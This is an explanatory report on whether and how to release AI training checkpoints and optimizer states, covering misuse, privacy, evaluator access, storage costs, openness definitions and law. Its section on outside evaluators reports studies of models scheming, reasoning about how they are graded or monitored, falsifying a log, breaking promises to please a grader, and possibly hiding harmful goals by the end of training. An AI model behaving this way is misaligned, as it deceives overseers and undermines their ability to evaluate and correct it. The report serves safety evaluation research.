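Withholding the optimizer state when publishing weights is a weak defence against misuse, because a user can rebuild its gradient averages or do without them. It does protect privacy, because people who don't have the training records can't compute their gradients.

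Under structured access, a developer would keep the checkpoints and let researchers run tests on them. Shevlane suggests letting academics run interpretability tests on a private model. Much of the research on how abilities form could be done this way, since measuring accuracy or word probabilities produces only a few numbers per checkpoint. Training a checkpoint further would be harder to arrange, because the developer would have to provide the hardware and supervise the training.

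Seger and colleagues recommended staged release and gated access for the most capable models, as summarised in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that when a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers should be able to download it. It argues that licences offer little protection, citing the alleged military use of Meta's models despite an explicit ban. But credentialed researchers can still lose or share a checkpoint they download, so this proposal protects less than access through an interface does.

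Critics of restricted access worry about who it excludes. *Beyond Release* notes that interpretability research often requires the weights themselves. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) describes access programmes for academics as valuable but raises the question of how to keep such programmes from deepening inequality between institutions. A related worry is that structured access gives companies too much power. Shevlane suggests in response that other organisations could decide who gets access, or that governments could regulate those decisions. *MAIAM* proposes that regulators administer the system.

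For a small model trained on public data, restricting access protects almost nothing and makes unplanned discoveries less likely. The safety argument for restriction is much stronger for a model near the frontier. No developer has published a series of checkpoints from such a model, so the main evidence of what researchers could learn from such a series comes from work done with developers' cooperation.

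### Outside evaluators and unreleased checkpoints

Outside evaluators usually see a model shortly before its release, as in several cases listed in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days in April 2026 to assess two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before launch. About a week is enough time to run prepared tests but not to study how training shaped the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing just before release is also too late, since some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally.

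A snapshot can also behave differently from the released model. In 2025 Apollo, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found such high rates of scheming that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. *notes on claude 4 system card* quotes Anthropic's reply, which attributed the results largely, but not entirely, to the snapshot's willingness to follow harmful instructions, a problem Anthropic had not yet addressed. The finding was a useful warning during development, but it could not establish whether the released model was safe.

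Longer collaborations have revealed more. Apollo and OpenAI studied checkpoints from part of the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes how the model increasingly reasoned about how its answers would be graded or monitored. In one test that gives the model a reason to falsify a log, a late checkpoint reasoned about grading or monitoring in 54.9% of its answers and took the misaligned action in 95.2%. The released model's figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. The researchers can't yet tell whether safety training made the model more honest or the model just stopped putting this reasoning into words, a question that testing only the released model would not have raised.

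Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, went further by fine-tuning the checkpoints. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task, and another on invented documents stating that it rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a task that required choosing between keeping a promise and finishing the work.

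| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also made both copies more honest by drawing attention to promises, so the difference between the copies is more informative than either copy's rate alone. That difference comes from one training run, although the late checkpoint was also more inclined to side with the grader on average across 14 coding tests. Restricted access made this study possible, but its main drawback is that other researchers can't repeat the experiment without OpenAI's permission.

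Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes making such studies routine. It argues that a model could learn to hide a harmful goal by the end of training, but an earlier checkpoint might still show it. In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the evaluator's tests on its own checkpoints and returns the answers. Apollo prefers to query the checkpoints directly so that it can investigate unexpected results. Either kind of test can run during training and need not delay a release.

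The commercial risk depends on what the evaluator sees. A rival could use large numbers of a model's reasoning transcripts to train an imitation, so Apollo suggests keeping the work on the developer's machines and limiting how much data can leave them. A training trick that can be described in one sentence is harder to protect, so Apollo relies on confidentiality agreements for those. It also suggests starting with old training runs, whose secrets are worth less. Apollo is "very uncertain" whether hidden goals are easier to detect partway through training. It plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in their adoption.

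Developers are starting to allow more of this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a team from the evaluation group METR "employee-like access". Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six of its staff to spend four months inside OpenAI assessing models throughout training, with the right to disclose publicly the limits they worked under. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes OpenAI's agreements with four such assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

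### Hosting and compression

For models that are safe to publish, the obstacle may be cost. Li and colleagues' estimate for the largest Pythia model, $5,000 a month for 11 TB, works out at about $455 per terabyte. The table applies that price to all 154 of its checkpoints:

| Files | Size | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 3.7 TB | $1,700 |
| Full training states | 26 TB | $11,800 |
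| Full training states, compressed 25-fold | 1 TB | $470 |

The last row assumes that ExCP, their compression method, would work as well on this model as on the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models they tested. ExCP stores only the changes in the weights and sets the least important changes to zero. It also sets the optimizer averages to zero for those weights and for others whose recent gradients have been small. It then rounds each remaining number to the nearest of 15 values, so that it fits in 4 bits, and compresses the result with an ordinary file-compression program.

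Li and colleagues tested this on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model that they trained themselves on about a twentieth of the usual data. It reduced a 4.53 GB checkpoint to 0.06 GB, or about 70-fold. The model's average test score fell only from 43.11 to 42.93, even though the researchers repeatedly stopped the run and resumed it from compressed files. The larger models' weights were already in a 16-bit format, which left less room for compression.

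Nearly all the saving comes from discarding information. Storing the changes and compressing them without loss reduced the file by only a quarter. A checkpoint compressed with loss is good enough for recovering from a crash or measuring general ability, but not for repeating a run exactly. The compression could also erase small traces that researchers look for, such as a slight change to the embedding of a rare token. Because each file records changes from the one before, someone who wants the hundredth checkpoint has to reconstruct the previous 99. A host could avoid this by storing a complete copy every so often.

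A simpler way to save money is to publish weights for every checkpoint but optimizer states for only a few, since experiments that need an exact restart can usually begin from any of several checkpoints.

### What definitions of openness require

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source software, drafted a definition of open source AI in 2024. Under version 0.0.7.1, a model's parameters "should include" checkpoints from key stages of training and the final optimizer state, where applicable. The organization weakened this to "might include" in version 0.0.8 and kept that wording in version 1.0. A developer can therefore publish neither and still meet the definition.

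The final text is firmer about code. It requires complete training code and a detailed description of the data, because it defines openness by what people need to modify a system. The weaker wording on optimizer states fits the evidence, since having those states saves little work for someone adapting a model. The case for including intermediate checkpoints is stronger, at least for people who want to add specialist knowledge before training ends.

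The Model Openness Framework, the basis for the checklist in the early drafts, requires more. It has three classes, and the top one requires checkpoints and logs from key intermediate stages, along with optimizer states "when applicable". The rule for the lowest class is confusing because it first recommends including the final optimizer state, then requires it when applicable, without explaining when that is. Under a strict reading, most open-weight models would not qualify for any class. White and colleagues probably did not intend this, since their summary table lists only final parameters at that level. Developers also classify their own models, so a strict reading may have little effect in practice.

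A model's licence also affects whether it counts as open. White and colleagues exclude BLOOM because its licence restricts how people may use it. The most open category in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is less strict. It requires weights, data and code without restrictions on use, but doesn't mention checkpoints.

### What the laws cover

The EU AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, "including the weights", along with information about its architecture and use. The Act doesn't require checkpoints or optimizer states, so publishing them brings no further exemption. Developers who qualify must still publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Models that pose systemic risk do not qualify, and the Act presumes such risk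 for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Training the largest Olmicro took less than a hundredth of that.

China's October 2026 draft export controls list 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. This would presumably cover checkpoints that anyone can already download. It is less clear whether a company that has released only its final weights would need a licence to release its checkpoints too. This matters because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models.

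In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, though the government has since used export controls to force the withdrawal of two models. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it gave officials any checkpoints from earlier in training.

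### Three releases compared

Suppose three developers each have a complete set of saved files. One has trained a 3-billion-parameter research model on public data. Another has a model close to the frontier and plans to release only a version with safeguards. The third, a hospital group, has fine-tuned a public base model once on 10,000 patient records, in batches of eight.

| Decision | Research model | Near-frontier model | Model trained on patient records |
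|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Publish | Publish only the safeguarded version | Share only after extraction tests, preferably through an interface |
| Early checkpoints | Publish, closely spaced | Could publish a few from the first 1% of pretraining | Withhold |
| Later checkpoints | Publish every 1,000 steps | Show to evaluators on the developer's machines | Withhold |
| Optimizer states | Publish about 20 | Withhold | Withhold |
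| Timing | At once | Review the withheld files as other open models improve | Delay doesn't help |

Releasing the research model's checkpoints is easy to justify, since the final base model and its data are public anyway. For 500 checkpoints, the weights alone take up 3 TB and full training states 21 TB. Publishing the weights of all 500, but optimizer states and 32-bit weights for only 20, takes 3.7 TB and still gives researchers plenty of points from which to resume training exactly. The developer should keep a record of any text it later removes from the data, because the checkpoints were trained on it.

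For the near-frontier model, the sensitive files are those with most of the finished model's ability but few of its safeguards. A checkpoint from the first 1% of pretraining is not one of them, because finishing the model would still take the other 99% of the pretraining compute, plus post-training. Releasing it would let researchers check whether the early changes seen in Pythia also occur at a much larger scale. It might also reveal something about the developer's data or methods, so the decision to release it is mainly commercial.

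Whether to publish later checkpoints depends on the safeguard. If the only safeguard is refusal training, the developer could reasonably publish a late pretraining checkpoint once comparable base models are available. If the safety case depends on unlearning, the developer should withhold every capable checkpoint saved before unlearning for as long as the targeted knowledge remains dangerous and hard to get elsewhere.

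The hospital group has the least to gain and the most to lose from publishing. With batches of eight, the last 80 records would account for about 65% of the weighting in Adam's first average at the end of training. If the group had trained with the same kind of privacy guarantee as VaultGemma, it could publish its checkpoints and averages on the same terms as Google. Otherwise, it could repeat the fine-tuning on invented records and publish every file from that run, so others could study the method without access to any patient's data.
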